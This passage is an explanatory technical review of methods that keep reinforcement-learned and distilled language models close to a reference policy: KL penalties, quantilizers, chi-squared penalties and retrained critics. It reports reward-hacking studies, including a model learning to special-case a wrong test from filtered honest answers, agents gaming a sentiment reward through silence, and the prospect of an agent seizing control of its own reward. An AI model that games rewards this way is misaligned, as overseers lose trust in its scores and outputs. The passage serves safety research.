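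Letting either stop token end an answer made no difference, because the training signal still treated them as different actions. Adding their probabilities and scoring them as a single "stop" action kept answers much closer to the teacher's length. Fine-tuning the student first may work partly by teaching it to stop the way the teacher does. The mismatch isn't the only cause of long answers, because in another model family, answers grew long again late in training, after the student had learned to stop as its teacher did.

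### Higher accuracy without new ability

Distillation worked well in Cui and colleagues' other two settings. Each teacher was the student's starting model, trained further with reinforcement learning. With the first teacher, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%, and no answers were severely repetitive. The team then asked whether the student could now solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

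Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model can still solve the problems it could solve before training. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 60% and the second never. Its average accuracy has risen from 5.5% to 30%, but it can now solve only one of the two problems. A tester needs many attempts to discover that the untrained model could solve the second problem. At a 1% success rate, 256 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success.

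Cui and colleagues therefore collected 256 answers to each of 90 problems from the model before and after training. If only a trained model had solved a problem, they drew another 768 answers from the untrained model, and they checked the solutions by hand. After these checks, the untrained model had solved every problem that a trained model had. The untrained model solved 73 problems, while the two trained models solved 65 and 63.

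These totals overstate how far the trained models fall behind the untrained one, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. Only the untrained model got extra attempts, and the manual review could only raise its total or lower the trained models' totals. The search for newly solvable problems is stronger evidence, because one valid example would have refuted the paper's claim.

Training mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve before training. With the first teacher, the success rate rose on 90.6% of these problems, and the average gain across all of them was 22.6 points. This helps a user who asks each question once. It also fits the earlier finding that a model trained with RISE solved more problems within 16 attempts, because raising a success rate from 1% to 20% greatly increases the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts but barely changes it within 1,000.

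The result may not extend to other kinds of teachers. Both successful settings used teachers made from the student's own starting model, and these may have had few new abilities to pass on. A larger teacher with different knowledge would be a harder test of the claim that on-policy distillation only redistributes what a student can already do.

### Which errors a student inherits

Unlike loops, which start with the student, some flaws start with the teacher, and *ErrOPD* tested which of these a student picks up. The task was to score eight items and return the results as a list. The researchers fine-tuned teachers from four model families so that they closed the list after the seventh item about a fifth of the time. Before distillation, the students did this in at most one of 808 samples.

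Every student trained on its own outputs for 42 steps, and the runs differed only in the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points. The same difference appeared for a duplicated item and for two kinds of error in database queries. It also appeared with a teacher that erred far more often, closing the list early 78% of the time. In that case, forward KL raised the error rate by 63 points and reverse KL did not raise it.

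This looks odd at first, because both divergences reach zero only when the student matches the teacher, errors included. The difference is in speed. Let p be the student's probability of the error at some point and q the teacher's. In a simplified model, one visit to that point changes the logarithm of the student's odds by

2η p(1 − p) [ log( q/(1 − q) ) − log( p/(1 − p) ) ] under reverse KL

2η (q − p) under forward KL

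where η is the learning rate. Reverse KL has the factor p because it trains on the student's own choices, so a choice that the student almost never makes produces almost no update. With q at 20% and η set to 1, the changes are:

| Student's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.008 | 0.399 |
| 1% | 0.064 | 0.380 |
| 10% | 0.146 | 0.200 |

The researchers tested this explanation by intervening in training. They increased the size of the reverse-KL update to match forward KL's, but only at the point where the list could end early, and they didn't change its direction. With this change, the students learned the error in every run, for both model pairs tested. Tripling the update there was enough to pass on 7 points. The simplified model correctly predicts which divergence passes on the error, but it predicts the speed badly, so it is unreliable for estimating how long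 developers can safely train.

Reverse KL only delays these errors, and sometimes not for long:

- If the student already makes the error in 0.11% of its samples, 42 steps are enough to raise the rate by about 12 points. For another pair of models, the threshold was somewhere between 0.09% and 0.33%.
- A common habit can bring a rare error with it. One student often ran past the end of the list, and its teacher's signal to stop sooner also taught it to stop too soon, which added 9 points. A teacher without the error corrected the habit just as well and passed on nothing.
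- Over 210 steps, three of eight runs with one model pair acquired the error, all at about the teacher's rate. The other five stayed almost free of it.

In mathematics runs with a learning rate ten times as high and batches eight times as large, the student also adopted the teacher's ordinary phrases within 30 steps, whether or not it had used them before. The delay may therefore matter little at the scale developers usually use.

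Reverse KL is also slow to teach a student its teacher's strengths if the student rarely produces them. Yu and colleagues found that the student typically gave a probability of about 0.0002 to tokens that the teacher favoured and the student neglected. Training the student directly towards those tokens raised accuracy from 6.9% to 18.3%. This delay may be one reason why Cui and colleagues found no newly solvable problems.

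The errors are also easy to miss in testing. Evaluators often have a model give its most likely token at every step, so an error with a probability of 20% never appears. Some students in *ErrOPD* scored nearly 100% on such a test but closed the list early in about a fifth of their sampled answers. *ErrOPD* recommends measuring error rates on sampled outputs before and after distillation.

### Extrapolation and the answer-length limit

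Extrapolation rewards whatever the student has already moved towards. In *ErrOPD*, a λ of 1.4 left most errors alone if plain distillation had not passed them on. Where it had, the increases were much larger:

| Student | Increase with λ = 1 | Increase with λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Made the error in 1.3% of samples | 19.8 points | 48.1 points |
| Made the error in 3.8% of samples | 16.5 points | 35.1 points |
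| Often ran past the end of the list | 9.0 points | 94.6 points |

The extrapolation formula predicts the first row fairly well. The student began at 1.3% and its teacher was at 19.4%, so for a λ of 1.4 the formula predicts about 43%, and the student ended at 49%. In the third row, the student needed a correction, but extrapolation amplified it until the student closed the list early almost every time.

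Extrapolation also lengthens answers, so its apparent benefit depends on the evaluator's length limit. *ErrOPD* repeated part of the original ExOPD mathematics experiment for 30 steps and tested the same trained models under two length limits. The figures cover two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

| λ | Cut off at 16,000 tokens | Accuracy, 16,000-token limit | Accuracy, 32,000-token limit |
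|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3% | 37.3% | 39.6% |
| 1.25 | 53.1% | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| 1.5 | 62.8% | 34.6% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 32.1% | 45.4% |

Extrapolation seems to harm the student under the shorter limit and help it under the longer one. Nearly all the answers that ran past 16,000 tokens finished within 32,000, and almost none of those checked were loops, so this is a different problem from the collapse. The student was reasoning longer and solving more problems that way. Whether that counts as surpassing plain distillation depends on how much the extra tokens cost. The row for 1.5 comes from a single training run, but the reversal between 1 and 2 appeared in all three pairs of runs.

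### Reward hacking learned from correct answers

One experiment with coding problems shows that a student can learn its teacher's flaws even when every bad answer is removed before the student sees it. Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test as a special case. The researchers counted doing so as a hack.

The teacher and the student were the same model, GPT-4o-mini, with different instructions. The teacher was told to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. The researchers drew ten answers per problem, kept only the honest ones and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They then removed the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the honest answers.

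On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than it had before training. Training it on its honest answers with the original prompt kept made it hack less. Training on the filtered answers with the instruction removed produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. This comparison is not quite fair, because the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt, so the model could have learned to hack only when told to.

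The most likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. The model mentioned the tests in half of the honest examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a special case for the incorrect test but then wrote the correct function. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the reasoning as well as the program, so the model learned to think about passing tests without being asked. On a new problem, thinking this way can lead it to write a hack.

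Another possibility is *subliminal learning*, in which a model's outputs pass its tendencies to a student in ways a reader can't see. Researchers have mainly observed this between copies of the same base model, so the team trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often before training. But every model hacked more than it did after training with the instruction left in. Subliminal learning may have contributed to the result for GPT-4o-mini, but it can't easily explain all of these results.

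The filter may have made the problem worse. If the honest answers that passed it came mostly from problems where a hack would be awkward, the remaining examples pair reasoning about special cases with programs where there was little room to use them. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help separate these explanations, but the researchers did not run that test.

They tried only this one kind of coding task, and they don't think the effect explains why leading models hack their rewards today. Still, the developers would have approved every final answer in the training set, so a student can learn the wrong way to reach an answer even from correct labels.

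## Keeping the trained model close to the reference policy

Reward exploits are often outputs that the model would rarely have produced before training. Developers therefore keep the model close to a reference policy π₀, usually with a KL penalty of weight β. The penalty protects against exploits only to the extent that harmful outputs are unlikely under the reference policy.

### What a KL penalty buys

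The best policy under the penalty, which weights each output by exp(r/β), reaches its average score at the smallest possible KL divergence from π₀. If scores under π₀ are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

gain in average score = σ²/β = σ √(2 KL)

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A divergence of 0.5 nats allows a gain of one standard deviation, 2 nats allow two, and 8 nats allow four, so doubling the gain requires four times the divergence.

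Staying close to the reference policy isn't always an advantage. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors in the score are light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit, true value grows without limit as β, the weight on the penalty, approaches zero. Under these conditions, the penalty only reduces the value the model achieves. It is useful when the relation between score and value no longer holds far from the reference policy.

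A reference policy that comes from demonstrations brings a guarantee with it. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a learner that first clones an expert and then trains by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty towards the clone. Compared with the best possible policy,

learner's shortfall ≤ ε_E + ε_RL + β KL(expert ‖ clone)

where ε_E is the expert's own shortfall and ε_RL is how far training stops short of the best penalised result. The proof is short. The learner could have adopted the expert's policy and paid a penalty of β KL(expert ‖ clone), so its penalised result is at most ε_RL worse than that. Leaving out its own penalty can only improve the result. If the expert is 2 points short, ε_RL is 0.5, β is 1 and the KL is 0.5, the learner is at most 3 points short.

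This bound uses the forward KL, which cloning minimises. The upper bound on that KL is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. Using ten times as many demonstrations also cuts the bound on the number of trial episodes to about a tenth.

This all assumes that the learner trains on the true reward. A second version of the theorem lets the learner estimate the reward from comparisons, but it requires people's choices to reflect the true reward apart from random noise, so they can't systematically favor long answers. We also can't infer much from the guarantee about whether the learner will surpass the expert. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the second version already requires enough demonstrations to make the clone nearly as good as the expert.

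### How far a rare behaviour can grow

KL divergence is an average, so a policy can spend its whole budget on one rare behaviour. Suppose the reference policy does something in one answer out of a million. Raising its probability to p, while keeping everything else in proportion, costs

p log( p / 0.000001 ) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p) / 0.999999 )

With a limit of 0.1 nats per answer, the behaviour can reach a rate of 1.2%. The rate can reach 9.5% at 1 nat and 76% at 10 nats, and at 13.8 nats the model can do it every time. For a 1,000-token answer, 10 nats looks like a tight limit because it is only 0.01 nats per token.

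Whether training uses the KL budget this way depends on the score. Kwa and colleagues show that when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, it can do so with very little KL. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy can raise the share of answers with errors above t to 10/t and keep the relative probabilities of the other answers the same, which adds at least 10 points to the average score. With t at 1,000, this changes one answer in a hundred, at a KL of 0.15 nats. With t at 100,000, it changes one in ten thousand, at a KL of 0.0024 nats. The average true value hardly changes, because nearly all the answers stay the same and the rest get their high scores from error. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain in average score would take 50 nats.

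To see whether a real reward model has this weakness, the team searched for token sequences that an open seven-billion-parameter reward model overrates. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for a chat model's ordinary text. But its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340, so using it in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average score by only 0.02. That is a small gain for such a large divergence, though the search covered a tiny part of all possible text.

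The penalty isn't always sufficient, even when the score's errors have light tails. Suppose the value of answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact except for middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the average, where its errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all of the very highest scores then belong to middling answers, so selecting for those scores brings the average value back to where it started.

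Bounding the reward with a cap or a sigmoid prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but it can introduce a different error when the real stakes have no such bound. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid losses beyond the cap.

### Penalties towards a learned imitator

Developers want a trained model to stay close to people they trust, but the KL penalty usually compares it with a reference policy that imitates people. Cloning barely penalises an imitator for occasionally doing something its demonstrator never does. If the trained policy is identical to such an imitator, its penalty is zero, even though its KL divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

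Cohen and colleagues argue that a better imitator would not solve this. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could describe the demonstrator and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that fits the demonstrations so far, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until something happens that has never happened before, and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Both programs fit the demonstrations equally well, so the longer one keeps its share of the weight.

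If the switch takes 20 extra bits to specify, that share is about a millionth. Once the event happens, an agent can follow the high-reward policy for the rest of its lifetime at a total KL of about log(2²⁰), or 13.9 nats. This figure does not depend on the demonstrator's real behaviour. The 20 bits are illustrative, and the true number depends on the length of the shortest program that specifies the reward and the event.

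More demonstrations hardly help, because there will always be some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The theorem shows that such policies fit within the budget, not that training will find them. The theorem also matters only where nearly maximal reward is dangerous, such as when an agent could get it by seizing control of its own reward.

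Their experiment tests part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher, and unmodified Mixtral played the student. A small sentiment model rated the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Over a 256-token conversation, the agent could move at most 10 or 20 nats from Mixtral. The team built this limit into the agent because an ordinary penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a stronger penalty kept it from learning anything.

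The agents learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counts as neutral, earns 0.5, and leaves room for many more replies. They used most of their KL budget in the first few turns to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so continuing added almost no KL. Similarly, a teacher model gives a student model's loop a high probability once the loop has started. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred unmodified Mixtral to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Longer conversations under the same total budget did not weaken the effect, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch total KL rather than KL per token.

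They doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations (about e¹⁰) has a teacher who keeps responding to a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from human behavior while staying within 10 nats of the model trained to imitate it. This is a plausible guess, not a measurement. The experiment also doesn't test one step of the theory, that high-reward policies are usually simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

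The team's proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis with enough weight about the demonstrator, and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives 50%, 40% and 10%. The pessimistic imitator gives them 50%, 30% and 0%. These add up to 80%, and it asks a person for help the other 20% of the time.

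If the hypotheses it keeps include the true one, this imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any limit on KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrator, so an agent within that limit can never take an action that the demonstrator would never take. The chance of needing help falls towards zero over time.

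Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several models together might work, but are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible. The method would also rule out good solutions that none of the experts would produce. For example, if none of them would ever solve a geometry problem by symmetry, an agent anchored this strictly could not find a three-line proof that uses it.

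### An imitator that is too confident

A penalty towards an imitator can also fail by being too strong. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force at a joint. For each situation, the cloned policy gives a mean action μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀. If the trained policy has the same standard deviation and a mean of μ, its KL from the clone is

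(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

A difference of 0.1 adds 0.5 nats to the penalty when σ₀ is 0.1, and 50 nats when σ₀ is 0.01. The standard deviation of a neural-network clone shrank towards zero in situations that the demonstrations never reached, where it should have been largest. The penalty was therefore harshest in those situations, and it forced the robot to copy the clone's poor guesses.

A door-opening experiment with a simulated hand compared clones that had the same mean actions but different uncertainty estimates. The mean actions alone succeeded about 80% of the time. When the uncertainty estimates came from neural networks, including groups of networks, the trained policies never succeeded more than 20% of the time and eventually got worse. Setting a minimum standard deviation did not fix this. When the estimates came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away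 from its data, success reached nearly 100%.

The Gaussian process added little computing time with 1,000 data points but almost quadrupled it with 15,000, so the remedy doesn't carry over easily to language models. The remedy also depends on a reward that developers can trust. Rudner and colleagues rewarded the hand only for opening the door, so freedom to explore unfamiliar situations was an advantage. Cohen and colleagues warn about the same freedom when the reward is a flawed proxy. Developers can't use a penalty to determine which unfamiliar situations call for freedom, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about those situations.

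### Penalising the situations a policy visits

Small changes in actions can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that controls insulin for simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy reward for keeping costs down. The trained policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy, so the KL divergence between their actions was small. But over time, the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

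Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy visits a situation and takes a given action there. If these frequencies are d for the trained policy and d₀ for the reference policy, the chi-squared divergence is

χ² = average of d/d₀ under the trained policy − 1

For a correlated proxy, whose scores s have a correlation of ρ with the true value v under the reference policy, they prove that

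(gain in v) / σ_v ≥ (1/ρ) [ (gain in s) / σ_s − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ]

where σ_v and σ_s are the standard deviations under the reference policy. The bound applies only if the trained policy avoids everything that the reference policy never does. When the right-hand side is positive, the policy has really improved. This suggests maximising the score minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_s √(1 − ρ²), so that a closer correlation calls for a weaker penalty.

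In the earlier example, half of the reference policy's answers are good and worth 1, half are bad and worth 0, and one bad answer in a thousand contains a phrase that wrongly earns 10. A policy that always uses the phrase makes it 2,000 times as likely. Its KL is only log 2,000, or 7.6, while its χ² is 1,999. In this example λ is 0.22, and the policy that maximises the penalised score gives good answers 95% of the time and uses the phrase in the other 5%. With a KL penalty, even the best β yields good answers only 59% of the time. A smaller β makes the phrase dominate, and a larger one leaves too many ordinary bad answers.

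Choosing λ requires estimating ρ, and rare exploits are easy to miss. A sample of 500 reference answers would have a 78% chance of containing no example of the phrase. In such a sample, score and value would agree perfectly, so ρ would appear to be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments where training on the proxy alone leads to exploitation. In the chatbot environment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

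| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

The advantage is large in the glucose and tomato tasks. For a chatbot that writes single answers, comparing visits is the same as comparing actions, so only the switch from KL to χ² matters, and the gain of 0.13 is within the variation between runs. A model that uses tools or holds long conversations is more like the insulin controller. These results also use the best penalty weight for each method, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward.

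In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published a robust version of the method. They treat the true reward as unknown, apart from its correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the model against the worst reward that fits. If g is the gain in score in standard deviations, the gain in true value in that worst case is

ρg − √(1 − ρ²) √( χ² − g² )

standard deviations. Subtracting g² means that the policy pays less for the part of its movement that was necessary to raise the score. In the phrase example, a policy that always gives good answers raises the value by 1 standard deviation. The earlier bound guarantees 0.55 of that and the new one guarantees 0.66.

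In tests on the same five environments, the robust policies did better against worst-case rewards and remained competitive on the true reward. A variant assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking. Developers can then use the worst-case weights to see which features the policy might be neglecting, but the variant loses its advantage when the true reward includes a feature they left out.

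Neither version reliably handles situations that the reference policy never visits, where the correlation places no limit on the true reward. In theory the penalty is infinite there and keeps the policy away, but a neural network has to estimate d/d₀. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original method still visited such situations because the network had trained too little. More training reduced these visits. Their own worst-case scores exclude runs with any such visits, so the scores don't measure the danger where it is greatest.

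### Quantilizers

Both divergences limit an average over outputs. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a limit on each output instead. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a *quantilizer*, ranks the reference policy's outputs by score, keeps the top-scoring outputs whose total probability under that policy is q, and samples from them in their original proportions. Each output it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, and all others get a probability of zero.

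Let c(y) be the harm from output y, which can't be negative. Then

average harm = Σ (π₀(y)/q) c(y) over the best fraction ≤ (1/q) × average harm under π₀

The designers don't need to know what the harm is, because the inequality holds for every possible c. No other policy that satisfies it for every c has a higher average score.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can increase average harm at most 100-fold over the reference policy. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million answers, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference policy is log 100, or 4.6 nats. A policy limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could cause the same disaster in 38% of its answers.

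A smaller q can be worse, even for the true objective. In the phrase example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 gives good answers 99.9% of the time. With q = 0.01 it gives them 95% of the time, and with q = 0.0005 it uses only the phrase.

The bound is useful only if the reference policy is already very safe. If that policy causes some harm in 1% of its answers, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 may cause that harm every time. The bound also covers only a single choice. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive decisions can make a particular sequence of actions up to 100¹⁰ times as likely, so it would have to rank whole plans to keep the 100-fold limit. If the reference policy imitates a demonstrator but has a 0.01% chance of doing something the demonstrator never would, the quantilizer may do it 1% of the time.

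Running a quantilizer is simple but slow. A developer can draw 1,000 answers from the reference policy, score them all and pick one of the top ten at random, which keeps the 100-fold limit. Getting the same behaviour while generating only one answer is harder. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

*When to use quantilization* argues that the method is the best choice when some actions are both fairly common and much better than average, and that plain imitation is often better otherwise. Quantilization suits a demonstrator who gives a better answer 5% of the time, because a quantilizer with q at 0.05 gives that answer every time if the score ranks it above the others. No value of q will produce an answer that the demonstrator never gives.

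## Tying the reward to what the reference was meant to capture

A limit on how far a model may move applies equally to all unfamiliar answers, so a strict limit rules out the three-line symmetry proof as well as the exploits. Developers can instead change the reward so that exploits no longer score higher than honest answers. The methods for doing this differ in how much real improvement they still reward.

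### Matching the demonstrations' score

The most cautious change is to stop rewarding high scores. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, reward a model for scoring the same as a demonstration:

R(x, y) = −( s(x, y) − s(x, y_d) )²

Here y is the model's answer, y_d is the demonstration for the same prompt, and s is the reward model's score. The method is called Reward Calibration from Demonstration. Only the score has to match, so the answer can be worded differently from the demonstration, which imitation doesn't allow. This is the distance penalty with the gap squared, so scoring 4 points above the demonstration is penalized as much as scoring 4 points below it.

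The team tried this on three tasks:

- *Continuing Wikipedia articles.* The score was the average log-probability that a frozen language model gave to each token. A model trained to maximise it wrote repetitive text in which a typical token had a probability of about 83%. With matching, the average score was within 1% of the real articles'.
- *Writing positive film reviews.* The score came from a sentiment classifier. Maximising it produced near-perfect scores and text that an AI judge found almost completely unnatural. With matching, the reviews were about as natural as those of a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, and they were positive more often.
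- *Summarising Reddit posts.* The demonstrations were summaries that annotators had preferred. The team first used a reward model alone, then added a second score for length.

| Summaries | Reward model's score | Length in tokens | Judge's success score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 0.03 | 44 | 0.76 |
| Maximising the score | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 |
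| Matching the score | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 |
| Matching score and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 |

Maximising the score did little visible harm here, perhaps because the reward model was good. Matching brought the score almost exactly to the demonstrations' level, but with summaries more than three times as long, so an equal score doesn't show that the model reached it in the same way as the demonstrator. Matching the length as well fixed this, and the team didn't have to decide how to weigh length against the reward score, because each had its own target.

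The drawback, as with any distance penalty, is that the model loses reward when it scores higher than the demonstrations. It can still surpass them in ways the score doesn't measure. Compared at the same length, the last model's summaries were rated above the demonstrations for success, accuracy and naturalness, though the judge and the summariser came from the same family of models and may share a style.

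Rita and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one by Moskovitz and colleagues, which finds the point where each score stops tracking quality and keeps the model from exceeding it. The model can still improve up to that point, but finding it requires a trusted measure of quality.

### A bounded reward centred on the reference

Preference As Reward, the sigmoid form that Fu and colleagues recommend, never punishes an answer for scoring too high. Its reward is

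R = (1/M) Σ σ( s − s_ref,m )

where the M reference scores belong to answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. At the start of training the difference is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest, so the model learns fastest there.

One reason to bound the reward is that high scores can be unreliable. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's predicted win rate with the verdicts of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed up to a predicted win rate of about 80%, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference. Beyond that, the win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3 fell. The sigmoid is still 64% as steep at that lead as at zero, so it weakens the model's incentive to raise its score further but doesn't remove it.

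The other reason is stability. Their main training method, proximal policy optimisation, uses a second network to predict rewards, and very large rewards make both its predictions and the updates to the model erratic. When they switched to GRPO, which has no such network, they saw no reward hacking even with unbounded rewards. Some of what looks like exploitation in their main experiments may therefore be unstable training.

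The January 2026 revision of the paper tests the method on a two-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates against the model from before reinforcement learning, corrected for length:

| Reward | After one full pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Several reward models merged into one | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
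| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The team picked the best checkpoints on different prompts, so a best checkpoint can score lower than the final model. Preference As Reward keeps the model good for longer, which gives developers more time to notice a problem and stop training, but it doesn't make the best model any better. It also held up over a second pass, unlike the merged and rescaled rewards, and it needed only one reference score per prompt. Fu and colleagues still expect reward hacking if training goes on long enough.

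### Critics retrained on the student's answers

If the scorer never changes, a student can learn to exploit its mistakes. Another way to anchor the reward is to keep retraining the scorer on the student's latest answers, with the reference answers as the standard. If the student starts padding its answers and the references are short, the scorer learns that padding is a sign of the student and stops rewarding it.

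Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed an early version in 2004, called apprenticeship learning. Christiano explains it in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*:

1. A classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from that of every policy the student has tried so far.
2. The student searches for a new policy that the classifier takes for the expert's.
3. The two steps repeat until the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

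The classifier has to be trained against earlier policies as well as the latest one. Otherwise, the student could return to an old exploit that the classifier no longer detects, and the cycle could repeat.

This closes off exploits that no expert would use, but the student can't do better than the expert and reproduces every quirk the classifier can measure. The student can also do much worse than the expert. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the student can't learn to. The classifier may learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A student that keeps trying for stars may then score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by playing differently.

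### Meeting halfway

Christiano's remedy is to have the human change his behavior too. In the fuller account on Arbital, a human called Hugh always succeeds at the task, but in a way that makes the classifier, Eva, mistake him for the AI system. The AI system, Arthur, only tries to make Eva mistake him for Hugh. In the video game, Hugh would notice Eva's rule and stop collecting stars.

Arthur can learn anything that both players can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. Christiano calls this the "intersection" of their abilities, and it may be less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving. But Hugh may use AI assistants, so the intersection isn't limited to what an unaided person could do.

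The scheme is a strong anchor because it rewards Arthur only for resembling Hugh, not for results in the world, and Hugh alone decides how to achieve the task. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, which gives him a reason to avoid it. But the scheme also requires Eva to tell success from failure, and Hugh to understand her well enough to know what lets her identify him. The second requirement seems hard to meet when Eva is a large neural network judging text.

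### Critics for language models

Recent language-model versions retrain the critic but keep the demonstrations fixed, so they lack Hugh's part of the arrangement. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong et al., 2025) used 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat as references. It trained a critic to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the student model's, and used the critic's score as the student's reward.

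Their clearest evidence for retraining the critic is a comparison with a frozen one. Against the frozen critic, the student was exploiting the reward after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. With retraining, it stayed stable for thousands of steps. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1, compared with 51.7 for its teacher and 50.0 for the untrained student. GPT-4o gave these scores, and the team reported the highest-scoring checkpoint whose answers were of acceptable length, so the narrow lead is weak evidence that the student surpassed its teacher.

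The theory suggests that a lead should be small. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal critic's score for an answer y is

log q(y) − log π(y) + a constant for the prompt

where q is the teacher and π the student. This is the reward in ordinary on-policy distillation, recovered from text alone. As under SPIN, a student that gives a better answer more often than its teacher does will eventually drop back to the teacher's rate.

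To keep the critic from forgetting, the team drew half of the critic's student answers from earlier versions of the student. This improved results by 1 to 2 percentage points and made the critic steadier. Using older answers also changes the target slightly. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the student has just matched it. If older students gave A half the time, the mix of old and new student answers is 65% A and 35% B, so the critic still scores A 0.77 higher than B. Training then pushes the student past the teacher, as in reward extrapolation, until newer answers replace the old ones.

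In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a critic to compare an expert's answer with the student model's. The critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, a smaller reward for declaring a tie, and nothing for being wrong. If the tie reward is 0.55, the critic should declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The student gets 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and, in the best-performing setting, 0.6 for a tie. The critic doesn't see the student's reasoning, so the student can develop its own way of reasoning toward an expert-like answer.

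| | Fine-tuning on expert answers | With the critic | Reinforcement learning with an exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Wins against expert poems, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 25.0% | none available |

For the smallest model, removing the store of old answers lowered accuracy in mathematics from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the level of plain fine-tuning. Removing the option of a tie lowered it to 38.6%. The gains are large for a method that needs only demonstrations, but GPT-5 still judged the experts' poems better three times out of four. A poem that was better than the expert's but recognisably different would earn no reward, because the critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's.

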